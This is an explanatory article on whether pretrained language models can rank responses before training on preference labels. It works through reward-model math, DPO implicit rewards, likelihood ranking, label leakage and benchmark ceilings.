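# How well language models rank responses before any training on preference labels

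## Preference labels, and what it would mean for them to create or select a concept

A large language model is first trained to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a stretch of text. Developers then usually train it further on human judgments of which of two responses to the same request is better. They often use these judgments to train a reward model, a copy of the language model that learns to score responses, and then use the scores to train a chatbot. But before the language model is trained on any of these judgments, it has already been trained on a large part of the web, where people often tell each other which answers are good, so it may already be able to distinguish better responses from worse ones.

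Researchers disagree about whether preference labels create a concept in a model or select one it already has, sometimes within one company. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) compared models trained on crowdworkers' judgments with plain language models on a small test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The trained models did much better, and the paper concluded that the crowdworkers' data had "taught preference models the desired lessons". *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025), by a mostly Anthropic team, argued that pretrained networks already represent ideas such as truthfulness and helpfulness, and that later training should only need to draw them out. The gap measured in 2022 would appear whether the judgments had put the concept into the network or had only indicated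 which of its concepts to use, so it does not settle the question.

### From next-token prediction to a reward model

A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next token. Given a question, it may answer or continue with more questions, because web pages contain both patterns. An instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further on example requests and answers. A preference-tuned model is one trained on preference labels, each of which records someone's judgment that one of two responses to the same prompt is better.

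OpenAI's InstructGPT project set the usual sequence of training steps, which *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes. The team started from GPT-3, a base model, and fine-tuned it on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. Labelers ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and nine ranked responses yield 36 pairs. The team trained a reward model on the pairs, then used reinforcement learning to push the instruction-tuned model towards high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents this as the standard pipeline. A common shortcut, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model. The log-ratio of the model's new probabilities to its old ones serves as an implicit reward.

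*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how little a preference label contains. The prompt is about Schrödinger's cat. Response A says that the cat illustrates quantum superposition, and describes the sealed box, the radioactive atom and the animal that is both alive and dead until someone looks. Response B is the same except that it replaces "superposition" with "entanglement". A is correct, and the label records that A beats B, but not why or by how much.

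To learn from such labels a reward model needs a link between scores and choices. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, describe the usual construction: take the language model, remove the layers that produce next-token probabilities, and put in a linear layer that outputs one number, r. The Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons, turns two such numbers into the probability that a rater picks A over B for prompt x:

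$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices more probable by minimising the average of −log P(chosen ≻ rejected) over all pairs. The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding ten points to every response's score leaves the loss unchanged. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, cautions that a reward in this sense is a modelling device and should not be confused with human values.

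One released reward model scored the correct cat response 4.48 and the wrong one, Response B, 4.47. Liu and colleagues also tried a Response C, which repeats B's error and adds a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics. It scored 4.66. If these are Bradley-Terry scores, the correct response has a 50.25% chance of being preferred to B and a 45.5% chance of being preferred to C.

### Scoring a ranking

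Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which a method ranks the response labelled better above the other. The reward model above gets A against C wrong. It gets A against B right by only a hundredth of a point, but the size of the margin does not count.

This measure doesn't require a reward model. A researcher can rank two responses by the probability a language model gives to their text (likelihood ranking), by the model's answer when asked which is better (prompted judgment), or by an implicit reward. The same measure can therefore be used to compare a base model with a finished reward model.

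Guessing scores 50% on pairs, and perfect accuracy is often impossible because raters disagree. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their own crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, and InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), which collected comparisons of summaries, researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and 80% on the easiest. Agreement rose to about 95% after they discussed the comparisons, which suggests that a fair part of the disagreement came from oversights. Some disagreement also comes from raters being inconsistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people who saw the same 75 comparisons again three days later chose the same side 68% of the time.

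The rest of the disagreement seems to reflect real differences of opinion. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) sorted cases of disagreement by hand and found that people split over length, layout, taste, and whether and how a model should refuse. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) found that some preferences stay ill-defined even under a structured annotation protocol. People could disagree even about the cat pair, since the atom and the cat in the thought experiment are entangled, and a lenient physicist might accept B.

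A model can agree with raters more often than raters agree with each other, so the agreement rate is not necessarily the ceiling. Lambert and colleagues roughly treat it as one when they put the ceiling of older test sets, including Anthropic's, at 60 to 70%. Suppose that on every pair each rater independently picks the more popular response with probability q. Two raters agree when both pick it or neither does, so the agreement rate is q² + (1 − q)². An agreement rate of 63% gives q ≈ 0.755. A model that always picks the more popular response will then match a single rater's label 75.5% of the time because, unlike a second rater, it adds no noise of its own. If instead 26% of the pairs are obvious to everyone and the other 74% are toss-ups, raters still agree 63% of the time, but no predictor can beat 63%. If researchers and crowdworkers are about equally reliable, the ceiling for Anthropic's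 data lies somewhere between 63% and 75.5%.

In *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of graphic designs with five raters per pair, a single rater matches the majority of the other four 74.1% of the time, and the best possible predictor would reach 76.7%. Adding raters makes the labels more reliable. In the summary data, the majority choice of three labelers matched researchers 77% of the time, against 72% for one labeler. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) calculates the same effect. In its noisiest scenario, a classifier's expected agreement with one rater is 74%, and larger panels bring the labels closer to the truth. A score of 70% can therefore be close to the best attainable on one test set and poor on another.

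### The test sets

Five sets of comparisons supply most of the evidence on ranking without labels. The labels that a set treats as correct are its benchmark labels, and their origin differs a good deal:

- HH-RLHF is Anthropic's crowdworker data. People chatted with a model and chose the more helpful of two responses, or, when they were trying to provoke it, the more harmful one. The project collected about 118,000 comparisons of the first kind and 44,000 of the second.
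- The Alpaca comparisons pair responses to short everyday instructions. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, collected human choices on such pairs and found that a held-out rater matches the majority of three others 66% of the time. Wen and colleagues take the majority of four human labels as correct.
- RewardBench, from Lambert and colleagues, has just under 3,000 pairs in chat, safety and reasoning, chosen so that the better response is better for a reason someone can check, such as a bug or a false statement in the other.
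- RewardBench 2, from Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, has 1,865 prompts. Most come with one good response and three bad ones, so that guessing scores 25%, and models score about 20 points lower than on RewardBench. A small subset called Ties has several right answers per question (any colour of the rainbow will do) and tests whether a model keeps all of them above the wrong ones.
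- RM-Bench has about 1,300 prompts. In most of it one model, GPT-4o, wrote both the correct response and the subtly wrong one, and each exists in a short, a long and a formatted version. When the wrong response has the showier style, a leading reward model scores 46.6%, below chance.

HH-RLHF and the Alpaca comparisons test agreement with people. RewardBench, its successor and RM-Bench mostly test whether a method finds the response that is correct, safe or on topic. A method can do well at one and badly at the other. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* shows this with votes from Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare two chatbots' answers. On hard prompts, the best judge, an ensemble of language models, matched the visitors' votes 68.6% of the time. A baseline that used only response length matched them 59.8% of the time, but averaged 46% on questions with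 verifiable answers. A base model could therefore score 60% on human votes just by picking the longer response, so that is the first explanation to check.

### Two leaks

A test is label-free only if neither the method nor the model's earlier training uses preference labels. This is hard to achieve because labels can leak in through either one.

Many released instruction-tuned models have also had preference training. Wen and colleagues note that Meta's Llama 2 chat models were trained on nearly 30,000 demonstrations and about 3 million human preference judgments. When Dubois and colleagues asked GPT-4 to choose between responses, it matched the human majority 65% of the time, almost as often as another person did. But GPT-4 had already been through preference training, so this result is little evidence of how well its base model would do. The preference labels used in training may even come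 from the same source as the test set. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024) counts more than 200 models trained on HH-RLHF.

Preference labels can also influence how a model behaves without any gradient step. The InstructGPT team trained one version of its model only on demonstrations, but picked the final checkpoint by its score under the reward model, which was trained on preference labels. The team also tested GPT-3 with a prompt that put it into an instruction-following mode. Two of the researchers had held a contest to write that prompt, and the reward model's scores decided the winner, so preference labels helped determine the behavior of a base model that had no preference training.

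Web text is the other leak, and it is harder to deal with. Recent crawls contain answers written by preference-tuned chatbots, along with people's comparisons of them and complaints about them. The web was also full of ratings long before chatbots. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) built preference data from Stack Exchange votes, Reddit and quickly reverted Wikipedia edits. Training on this data before fine-tuning on only 500 or 5,000 task-specific examples gave better accuracy than fine-tuning alone. A base model trains on much of the same kind of text, although it isn't arranged into preference pairs.

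How much this undermines a test depends on what has leaked. If the training text included the test pairs with their labels, a high score may reflect memorisation. Wen and colleagues argue against this for their own results, noting that the Llama base models scored near chance on the benchmarks when simply prompted (about 50% on Alpaca) and that the production data in their largest experiment was not in the model's pretraining text. These are good reasons to doubt that the models memorised the answers, but a base model could still have learned what chatbot raters like from chatbots' own output. In that case, the preference labels used to train those chatbots would have influenced the base model indirectly. Base models trained before chatbot text spread over the web, such as those of 2021, avoid that problem. All base models, however, learn from ordinary human opinion about good and bad answers,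 which is presumably where a label-free concept of a good response would come from.

### Four things labels might do

Before training on preference labels, a network may already compute many quantities about a response, such as whether its statements are true, how long it is, whether it is polite, and whether it would help someone do harm. Preference labels could turn such a network into a good reward model in four ways.

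Preference labels might select a concept the network already has. If so, the network already represents something close to "a good response", and training on the labels teaches it to output that quantity. One argument for selection is that base models are more competent than they look. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) cites work in which base models, given enough attempts at a problem, match or beat their tuned versions. However, that evidence is about producing answers, and a model that gets one answer in a hundred right may still be unable to identify which one.

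Preference labels might weight several existing concepts. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) observes that a rater considers helpfulness, correctness, safety, politeness and clarity together, then gives a single verdict. Someone has to decide how much weight each quality gets, because web text doesn't settle it, and those weights can easily change. The InstructGPT team put helpfulness to the user first when labelers judged training data, but told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Weights can also come out wrong. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that preference models favoured structured responses 89.5% of the time in its tests, and traces such biases in part to quirks of the training data. Response C's win over the correct cat response looks like the same kind of error, with too much weight on length.

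Labels might shift a concept's boundary. RM-Bench includes some prompts for which a refusal is the worse response, such as "How to kill an enemy in Video Game?", and others for which a refusal is the better one. A base model may well have a concept of a harmful request but place its boundary differently from the raters. It would then rank the wrong response higher for every prompt that falls between the two boundaries.

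Or labels might create a distinction that the model did not draw at all.

These possibilities lead to different expectations. The label counts below are rough orders of magnitude.

| Role of labels | Accuracy without labels | Labels needed | Training on coin-flip labels | Arbitrary preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Select one concept | Near the ceiling once a prompt or method hits on the concept | Tens to hundreds | Can still help, by showing the form of the task | Cheap if one existing feature matches them, otherwise costly |
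| Weight several | Above chance, but poor on pairs where the features conflict | Hundreds or more, rising with the number of features | Can help where the features agree | Cheap if a mix of existing features matches them |
| Shift a boundary | High on clear cases, consistently wrong on borderline ones | Few, if they fall on borderline cases | Can help on clear cases only | Cheap if they move an existing line |
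| Create a distinction | Chance, with every prompt and method | Thousands, with gains that continue as data grow | No help | No costlier than natural preferences of equal complexity |

The number of labels needed to select a concept has a simple lower bound. Suppose the network computes 1,000 features that the labels might be tracking, and each labelled pair rules out half of the remaining candidates. Ten error-free labels then identify the right feature, since 2¹⁰ is about 1,000. But *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) finds both wrong and ambiguous labels in preference data, and Dubois and colleagues flipped a quarter of their simulated labels at random to imitate human inconsistency. A label that is wrong a quarter of the time carries about 0.19 bits of information instead of 1, so identifying the feature takes at least 53 labels instead of ten. Unbiased flips like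 these increase the number of labels needed without changing which feature the labels point to.

In practice, the number of labels needed will be higher because features are correlated. The longer answer is often also better formatted and more accurate, so a comparison between the two rules out few candidate concepts. Even so, a few hundred labels should be ample to select a concept. In Anthropic's project, accuracy kept rising roughly with the logarithm of the amount of data, over a dataset of well over 100,000 comparisons. Selection alone does not predict this continued rise, but either finer estimates of many weights or new distinctions would explain it.

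When a preference is arbitrary, labels can be necessary even though they only select a concept the model already has. Wen and colleagues built a set of poem pairs in which the better poem is whichever one mentions the sun. Their label-free method, which looks for labels that are consistent with each other according to a base model, did no better than guessing. Any language model of that size can distinguish poems that mention the sun from poems that don't, but nothing in the task indicates that they should be sorted that way. A few dozen labels would probably be enough to indicate it. Wen and colleagues would say that the feature is not salient, meaning that the model does not readily sort examples by it when nothing specifies which feature to use.

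Testing whether labels can create a concept would require a preference unrelated to anything the network already computes, such as favouring responses whose length in characters is divisible by seven. This preference should be no more complicated than the natural preference it is compared with, or the comparison will only show that complicated rules take longer to learn. If labels routinely create concepts, the network should need about the same number of labels to learn either preference, but if they select existing concepts, it should need far fewer to learn the natural one.

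One dataset can contain several kinds of labels. The label on the cat pair may only train the network to favor accuracy, while the label on a pair of refusals in the same batch shifts the boundary of a concept.

### Ranking responses and acting on the ranking

People who say that a base model "already knows" what a good response is may mean any of three things. One is that the model can tell accurate from inaccurate when asked. For example, it picks superposition when asked whether Schrödinger's cat illustrates superposition or entanglement. Another is that accuracy affects how the model sorts or scores responses even when nobody has mentioned accuracy. The strongest is that the model itself writes the accurate sentence, even where an inaccurate one would read better or please the user more.

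A prompted judgment is evidence that the model can draw the distinction, while likelihood rankings and label-free sorting are evidence about whether it does so without being asked. No ranking test can show whether the model acts on the distinction when it writes its own responses, because all of these tests use responses written by somebody else.

In the standard pipeline, a reward model can rank every pair correctly without changing what the chatbot writes, until a further step applies those rankings to the chatbot's responses. Dubois and colleagues compared several such steps, using a reward model trained on human choices. Their instruction-tuned starting model won 44.3% of human comparisons against an OpenAI model. Sampling 1,024 responses and keeping the one with the highest score raised the win rate to 50.7%. Training the model on its own top-scoring responses raised it to only 45.7%,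 while reinforcement learning raised it to 55.1%. Malik and colleagues found that the result can be markedly worse when the reward model comes from a different model family than the chatbot it trains, however well that reward model scores on a ranking benchmark.

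## What reward a language model's probabilities imply

A base model gives every response a probability, though it has no separate output for scoring it. *Generalist Reward Models* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the probabilities are enough, because any model trained on next-token prediction already contains a general-purpose reward model, and it offers a proof. If this is right, preference labels at most select something the model already has.

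The mathematics behind this claim came from preference training, where researchers had found that a reward can be rewritten as a ratio of two models' probabilities. The algebra is sound, but it can't show whether the resulting reward is the one raters have in mind, because that depends on why people write what they write.

### From a reward to a ratio

In the standard pipeline, the penalty for drifting from the starting model is usually β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average log-ratio of the new model's probabilities to the old one's, taken over the new model's responses. For a prompt x, training looks for the model π that maximises

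$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\,r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

where r is the reward and π_ref is the reference model, the one training starts from.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced DPO, derive the solution in a few lines. Multiply the reference model's probability for each response by exp(r/β), then divide by the total, Z(x), so that the results sum to one:

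$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

Substituting this expression for r into the objective gives β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence of π from π\*. The first term does not depend on π. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so π\* maximizes the objective.

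The formula for r gives the implicit reward. Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, which nobody can compute. We can rank responses without it because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels.

Suppose there are only two possible responses to a question about Schrödinger's cat. The reference model gives the correct one a probability of 0.6 and the wrong one 0.4, their rewards are 1 and 0, and β is 0.5. Multiplying each probability by exp(reward/β) gives 4.43 and 0.40, which sum to Z = 4.83, so the optimal model gives the responses probabilities of 0.917 and 0.083. β times the log-ratio of the optimal model's probability to the reference model's is 0.21 for the correct response and −0.79 for the wrong one. Each value is below the true reward by β log Z, which is 0.79, so the difference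 between them is exactly 1, the same as between the true rewards.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this formula as a Bayesian update, and *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) repeats the interpretation. The reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and the tuned model is the posterior. The log-ratio therefore measures only what tuning changed. If a base model already gave accurate responses a higher probability, and tuning didn't change that, the ratio would not reflect it. This makes the ratio of a preference-tuned model to its base poorly suited to measuring what the base model had already learned.

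### Any two models define a reward

The derivation also works in reverse. For any two models, if one is the reference and the reward is defined as β times the log-ratio of the other model's probabilities to the reference's, then Z(x) is exactly 1 and the other model is the optimum for that reward. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, point out that this holds for any fine-tuned model and its base, however the model was tuned. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) relies on this for both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The two models need not be related, so the log-ratio of Llama's probabilities to Gemma's can also be treated as a reward.

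This guarantees that a reward exists, but not that it is related to quality. For example, a model fine-tuned on pirate stories defines a reward for sounding like a pirate. Swapping the two models in the ratio reverses every ranking, so a ratio that ranks 80% of pairs correctly would rank 20% correctly after the swap. The algebra doesn't determine which order to use.

DPO's reward tracks quality because DPO fits it to preference labels. Its loss is the reward model's loss with the log-ratio in place of the score:

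$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(\ell_A - \ell_B)\big)$$

Here ℓ_A is the log-ratio for the preferred response, ℓ_B is the log-ratio for the other, and σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry formula. The paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", describes a model that has gone through this training, not a base model.

An implicit reward is label-free only if neither model has learned from preference labels, and a model can learn from them even when its training loss doesn't compare pairs. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues had no suitable instruction-tuned model to use as the reference in their dialogue experiment, so they fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, a base model, on the preferred responses from HH-RLHF. Raters had picked those responses, so the ratio of the reference model's probabilities to the original Pythia's contains preference information even before DPO starts.

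The models Mitchell and colleagues used don't qualify either. The Llama 2 chat models had preference training. Vicuna and the Falcon chat models were trained on conversations between people and chatbots. For Vicuna, the chatbot was ChatGPT, which had already had preference training.

Their experiment still offers evidence about what pretraining and tuning each contribute to a good response. They took the log-ratio of a small tuned model's probabilities to those of its base model and added it to the log-probabilities of a much larger base model, which imitates tuning the larger model. With GPT-4 as the judge, a larger base model mostly made responses more factual, while a larger tuned model mostly made them more helpful. Combining a large base model with a small model's tuning achieved nearly 70% of the available gain in factuality. This fits the idea that accuracy comes mostly from pretraining,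 although the experiment measured what the combined models wrote and not how they ranked responses.

### A reward from a single model

Li, Xu and colleagues derive a reward without a second model. They use inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that would explain an expert's behaviour. Here the experts are the people who wrote the training text, and the behaviour is their writing. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the action is the next token.

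The version they use looks for a reward function that scores the experts' tokens as high as possible relative to the best score any policy could get. A policy is a rule for choosing tokens, such as a language model. Each policy's score also includes a bonus for randomness, weighted by α, because people don't always write the same thing.

For any given reward, let Q(s, a) be the total future reward, including the bonus, from writing token a in state s and then continuing optimally. The best policy gives each token a probability proportional to exp(Q/α). A language model likewise gives each possible next token a probability proportional to the exponential of its logit, the raw score the model computes for that token.

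The next step is to search over Q instead of over rewards, which is allowed because each determines the other. Most terms then cancel, and what is left to maximise over the training text is

$$\sum \left[\,Q(s,a) - \alpha\log\sum_{a'}\exp\!\left(\frac{Q(s,a')}{\alpha}\right)\right]$$

Each term is α times the log-probability of the token the author wrote. Maximising the sum is therefore the same as next-token training, and a model's logits solve the inverse problem to the extent that the model has minimised its training loss. *Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) proves a very similar equivalence for supervised fine-tuning. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) had already shown that any language model's logits are the optimal Q for some reward. That result holds even for an untrained network, so the newer proof is interesting because it links the logits to the behaviour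 of the people who wrote the text.

To get a reward for each token, write V(s) for α log Σ exp(Q/α), the total value of a state. Then

$$\hat r(s_h,a_h) = \alpha\log\pi(a_h\mid s_h) + V(s_h) - V(s_{h+1})$$

Adding this up over a response makes the values cancel in sequence: each V appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, except for the first, which belongs to the prompt, and the last, which is zero. The total is

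$$\hat r(x,y) = \alpha\log\pi(y\mid x) + V(x)$$

V(x) is the same for two responses to the same prompt, so the reward model derived from the language model ranks them by their probability. This is ordinary likelihood ranking, which doesn't require the theory.

Suppose a three-token response has log-probabilities of −1, −2 and −0.5, the values before each token are 5, 4 and 6, and α is 1. The token rewards are then 0, −4 and 5.5. They add up to 1.5, which is the response's log-probability, −3.5, plus the prompt's value, 5.

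The model's probabilities determine the total reward, up to a term that depends only on the prompt, but they don't determine the reward of each token. The token rewards above therefore don't show that the second token is a mistake or that the third is excellent. As Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues note, adding the same number to every logit at one position leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Adding 3 at the second position changes the token rewards to −3, −1 and 5.5. The total is still 1.5, but the first token now has the lowest reward.

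In their own tests, Li, Xu and colleagues give later tokens less weight instead of using the plain sum. On RM-Bench each token counts 0.93 times as much as the one before, down to a floor of 0.03, so in a 300-token response the first 49 tokens carry about 65% of the weight. With unequal weights the values no longer cancel. In the three-token example the weighted total is 1.04 before the shift in logits and 0.83 after it, although the two sets of logits give identical predictions. Their RM-Bench scores therefore do not test the reward in the theorem. The scores also come from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with preference training.

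### What people write and what raters prefer

Li, Xu and colleagues' first theorem bounds the error in the preferences this reward implies. Suppose the text's writers maximize a true reward r\* plus the bonus for randomness. Let ε be the largest gap between the model's log-probability and the writers' for any token in any context. Then for responses of up to H tokens, the model's reward implies preference probabilities within αHε/2 of the true ones.

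Under the premise, the true difference in reward between two responses is α times the difference between the authors' log-probabilities. The difference implied by the model uses the model's log-probabilities instead. Each response contributes an error of at most αHε, and the slope of the logistic function is at most 1/4, which gives the bound.

Even under that premise, the guarantee is weak for responses of ordinary length. If α is 1 and the model is extraordinarily good, with every token's probability within about 1% of the authors', then ε is 0.01 and the bound for 100-token responses is 0.5. If raters favour one response 75 to 25, the model's probabilities could therefore imply a split of 25 to 75. This is the worst case. In practice, errors on different tokens will partly cancel, but the theorem doesn't quantify how much.

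The premise is the larger problem. If authors write optimally for r\*, then r\* has to be α times the log-probability of what they write, plus a term in the prompt. With α equal to 1, the theorem's raters prefer response A to response B with probability

$$\frac{p(A)}{p(A)+p(B)}$$

where p is how often people would write each response. Changing α makes the raters more or less decisive but never changes which response they favour. The premise thus amounts to assuming that people prefer whatever people are more likely to write.

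For some text this is a reasonable approximation. Someone who writes a demonstration for a chatbot company is trying to produce what a rater would like, and so is a careful contributor to Stack Exchange. But web text also includes advertising, jokes, arguments and guesses. Their authors may be writing optimally for some reward, but there is no reason to expect that reward to match a stranger's later judgment of which answer is more helpful. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A model of what people write should produce it about half the time, while a developer wants a model that can identify the misconception and doesn't repeat it. Under the theorem, that even split would imply that raters are indifferent between the misconception and the truth.

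Ranking responses by likelihood can even favour an error that most people don't make. Suppose 90% of writers answer a question correctly, split evenly among 100 wordings, while the other 10% all give the same wrong answer in the same words. A model that matches these frequencies gives each correct response a probability of 0.9% and the wrong one 10%, so the wrong response ranks above every correct one. The model assigns a total probability of 90% to correct responses, but a comparison of two individual responses doesn't use that total.

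There is also direct evidence that the most probable text isn't the best. *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (Tan, Valvoda and colleagues, 2024) reviews several studies in which human ratings rise with a text's probability up to a point and then fall. The turning point is close to the average information content of human writing, so text much more predictable than what people normally write gets worse ratings. If probability were the raters' reward, ratings would keep rising with it.

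Their own result gives a reason to expect trouble with chatbot responses in particular. Under the KL-penalised optimum, a tuned model's log-probability for a text is the base model's log-probability plus r/β, minus a constant. In a large sample of the tuned model's output, the average of the tuned model's log-probabilities settles near a fixed number. The other two averages must therefore trade off:

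$$\text{average base log-probability} + \frac{\text{average reward}}{\beta} \approx \text{constant}$$

With β equal to 1, a sample whose average base log-probability is 2 lower will have an average reward about 2 higher. This is a selection effect, because text that is improbable under the base model appears in the tuned model's output mainly when its reward is high enough to compensate. The result applies to averages over large samples, not to two answers to one prompt, so it doesn't imply that likelihood ranking must fail on any given test. But several of the test sets contain responses from preference-tuned models, and a base model's likelihoods could look less informative on these sets than they are on text in general.

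Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), who build on Li, Xu and colleagues' reward in *LC-ERD*, share the worry. They accept the derivation but object that the reward mainly measures "statistical likelihood rather than deductive soundness". To correct it, they sample several solutions to a problem, keep those that pass a check on the outcome, and reward reasoning that stays close to what those solutions have in common. They report gains of 8.5 to 14.2% in reasoning accuracy over methods that use the uncorrected reward. The method uses no preference labels, but the outcome check adds information about correctness that the model's probabilities did not provide.

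Li, Xu and colleagues' second theorem, about training on the reward, depends on the same premise. When a model imitates experts, its error can grow with the square of the response length, because one bad token puts the model in an unfamiliar context where it makes more mistakes. Reinforcement learning on the extracted reward reduces this to linear growth. For a 100-token response, the bounds are proportional to 10,000ε for imitation and 100ε for reinforcement learning.

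In this training, the total reward is the log-probability plus a constant, so the policy with the highest reward always writes the most probable response. If the training also included the bonus for randomness at the same weight α, the original model would already be the best policy. Any improvement therefore comes from concentrating probability on the responses the model already gave the highest probability. This could well help in mathematics, where correct answers tend to agree with each other more than wrong ones do, and training raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average on five mathematics benchmarks from 33.0 to 38.8. For open-ended responses, the studies that Tan and colleagues review suggest that too much concentration would hurt.

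### Adding up log-probabilities or averaging them

A token's log-probability is never above zero, so an extra token can only lower the sum of a reply's log-probabilities or leave it unchanged. Suppose a 10-token reply averages −1.0 per token and a 100-token reply averages −0.8. Their sums are −10 and −80, and the difference of 70 makes the short reply about 10³⁰ times more probable, even though the long reply is more predictable token by token. Ranking by the mean reverses the order.

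*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) rightly treats the sum and the mean as distinct rewards. The theory supports only the sum. Dividing by length is a practical fix, but it favors repetition, because repeated text is easier to predict. If the 10-token reply says the same thing again at −0.1 per token, the sum falls slightly, from −10 to −11, while the mean improves substantially, from −1.0 to −0.55.

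The choice between sum and mean can decide the outcome of a test. Picking the longer response matches nearly 60% of the Chatbot Arena votes, so a summed likelihood that mostly picks the shorter one could score below chance there, even if the model represented quality very well. A mean could score above chance there merely because it favours longer responses. Pairs that differ by a few words mostly avoid this problem. The correct and incorrect cat responses have almost the same length, so sum and mean should nearly always rank them the same way.

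Li, Vu and colleagues deal with length by returning to a ratio of two models' probabilities. They fine-tune a base model on demonstrations, save a copy halfway through, and score each token by how much its log-probability rose between the halfway copy and the final model. This difference can be positive or negative, so an extra token no longer automatically lowers the response's score. In one example, a worker earns 1.2 times the regular hourly rate for overtime. When the researchers changed the 1.2 in a correct solution to 2.2, the score dropped at the wrong digit and stayed about the same on most other tokens.

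The method uses no preference labels, but other language models wrote many of the demonstrations, so the demonstrations may contain some preference information. The claim that the ratio cancels length bias is a little too strong, because the ratio removes the built-in penalty for length but can replace it with a bonus. If the second half of training raises the log-probability of typical tokens by 0.05 each, a 10-token reply gains 0.5 and a 100-token reply gains 5.

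### One model under two prompts

A single model can supply both probabilities in the ratio if they are computed for the same response after two prompts, one introducing a good answer and the other a bad answer. If the model is a base model trained without preference data, the score uses no preference labels, and Bayes' rule gives it an exact meaning.

Suppose someone picks one of the two prompts at random, the model writes a response y to the question x, and you see only the response. The log-odds that it came from the good prompt are

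$$\log\frac{P(\text{good}\mid y,x)}{P(\text{bad}\mid y,x)} = \log\frac{\pi(y\mid \text{good},x)}{\pi(y\mid \text{bad},x)} + \log\frac{P(\text{good})}{P(\text{bad})}$$

The last term reflects how often the person picks each prompt. It is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it cancels when we compare two of those responses, just as Z(x) did.

This score can disagree sharply with raw likelihood:

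| Response | Log-probability, good prompt | Log-probability, bad prompt | Log-ratio | Chance of the good prompt, if both are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −40 | −43 | 3 | 95% |
| Second | −30 | −29 | −1 | 27% |

The second response is more probable under both prompts, and about 22,000 times more probable under the good one, so ranking by likelihood puts it first. But the ratio puts the first response ahead by 4. The second might be a short stock phrase that fits almost anywhere and so gives little evidence of which prompt produced it. Factors that make a text improbable under both prompts, such as its length or a rare name, cancel out in the ratio. This also makes the stock-phrase problem from the previous example less severe.

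*Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) uses this ratio to score responses. For harmlessness, one prompt describes the coming response as law-abiding, ethical and inoffensive, and the other as illegal, unethical and toxic. If a user writes that they hate their teacher and the reply begins "That is", the word "not" is more likely to come next under the first prompt, and "good" under the second.

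Their justification requires more than Bayes' rule. They assume that for any quality there are two prompts such that each token's probabilities under them match the chance that the token improves the response, and they concede that this may be a little strong. The Bayesian version holds without this assumption, but it only addresses which prompt a response came from. It can be used to judge quality only if the texts a model writes under the two prompts differ in the way raters care about.

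On PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of comparisons about safety, the ratio agreed with human judgments much more often when the model had written the responses itself. When the model had written one response under each prompt, the ratio agreed on 79.4% of pairs for the 7-billion-parameter model and 80.4% for the 13-billion-parameter one. On the dataset's original pairs, which came from elsewhere, it agreed on 51.0% and 53.6%. Both models were versions of Llama 2 instruction-tuned on the Alpaca demonstrations, which an OpenAI model had written, so the test is not strictly label-free.

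Bayes' rule explains much of this gap. In the first case, one response came from each prompt, and the ratio is the ideal way to tell which came from which. In the second, neither response came from either prompt, so the ratio compares two wrong explanations of where the responses came from. Liu, Bai and colleagues give a compatible explanation, which is that texts from other sources differ in many ways besides harmlessness, and those differences also affect the ratio.

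However, the model appears to do more than recover the prompt. When it wrote both responses under the same prompt, so that there was nothing to recover, GPT-4 still tended to prefer the one with the higher score. The model can apparently distinguish harmless responses to some extent, at least in the kind of text it writes itself.

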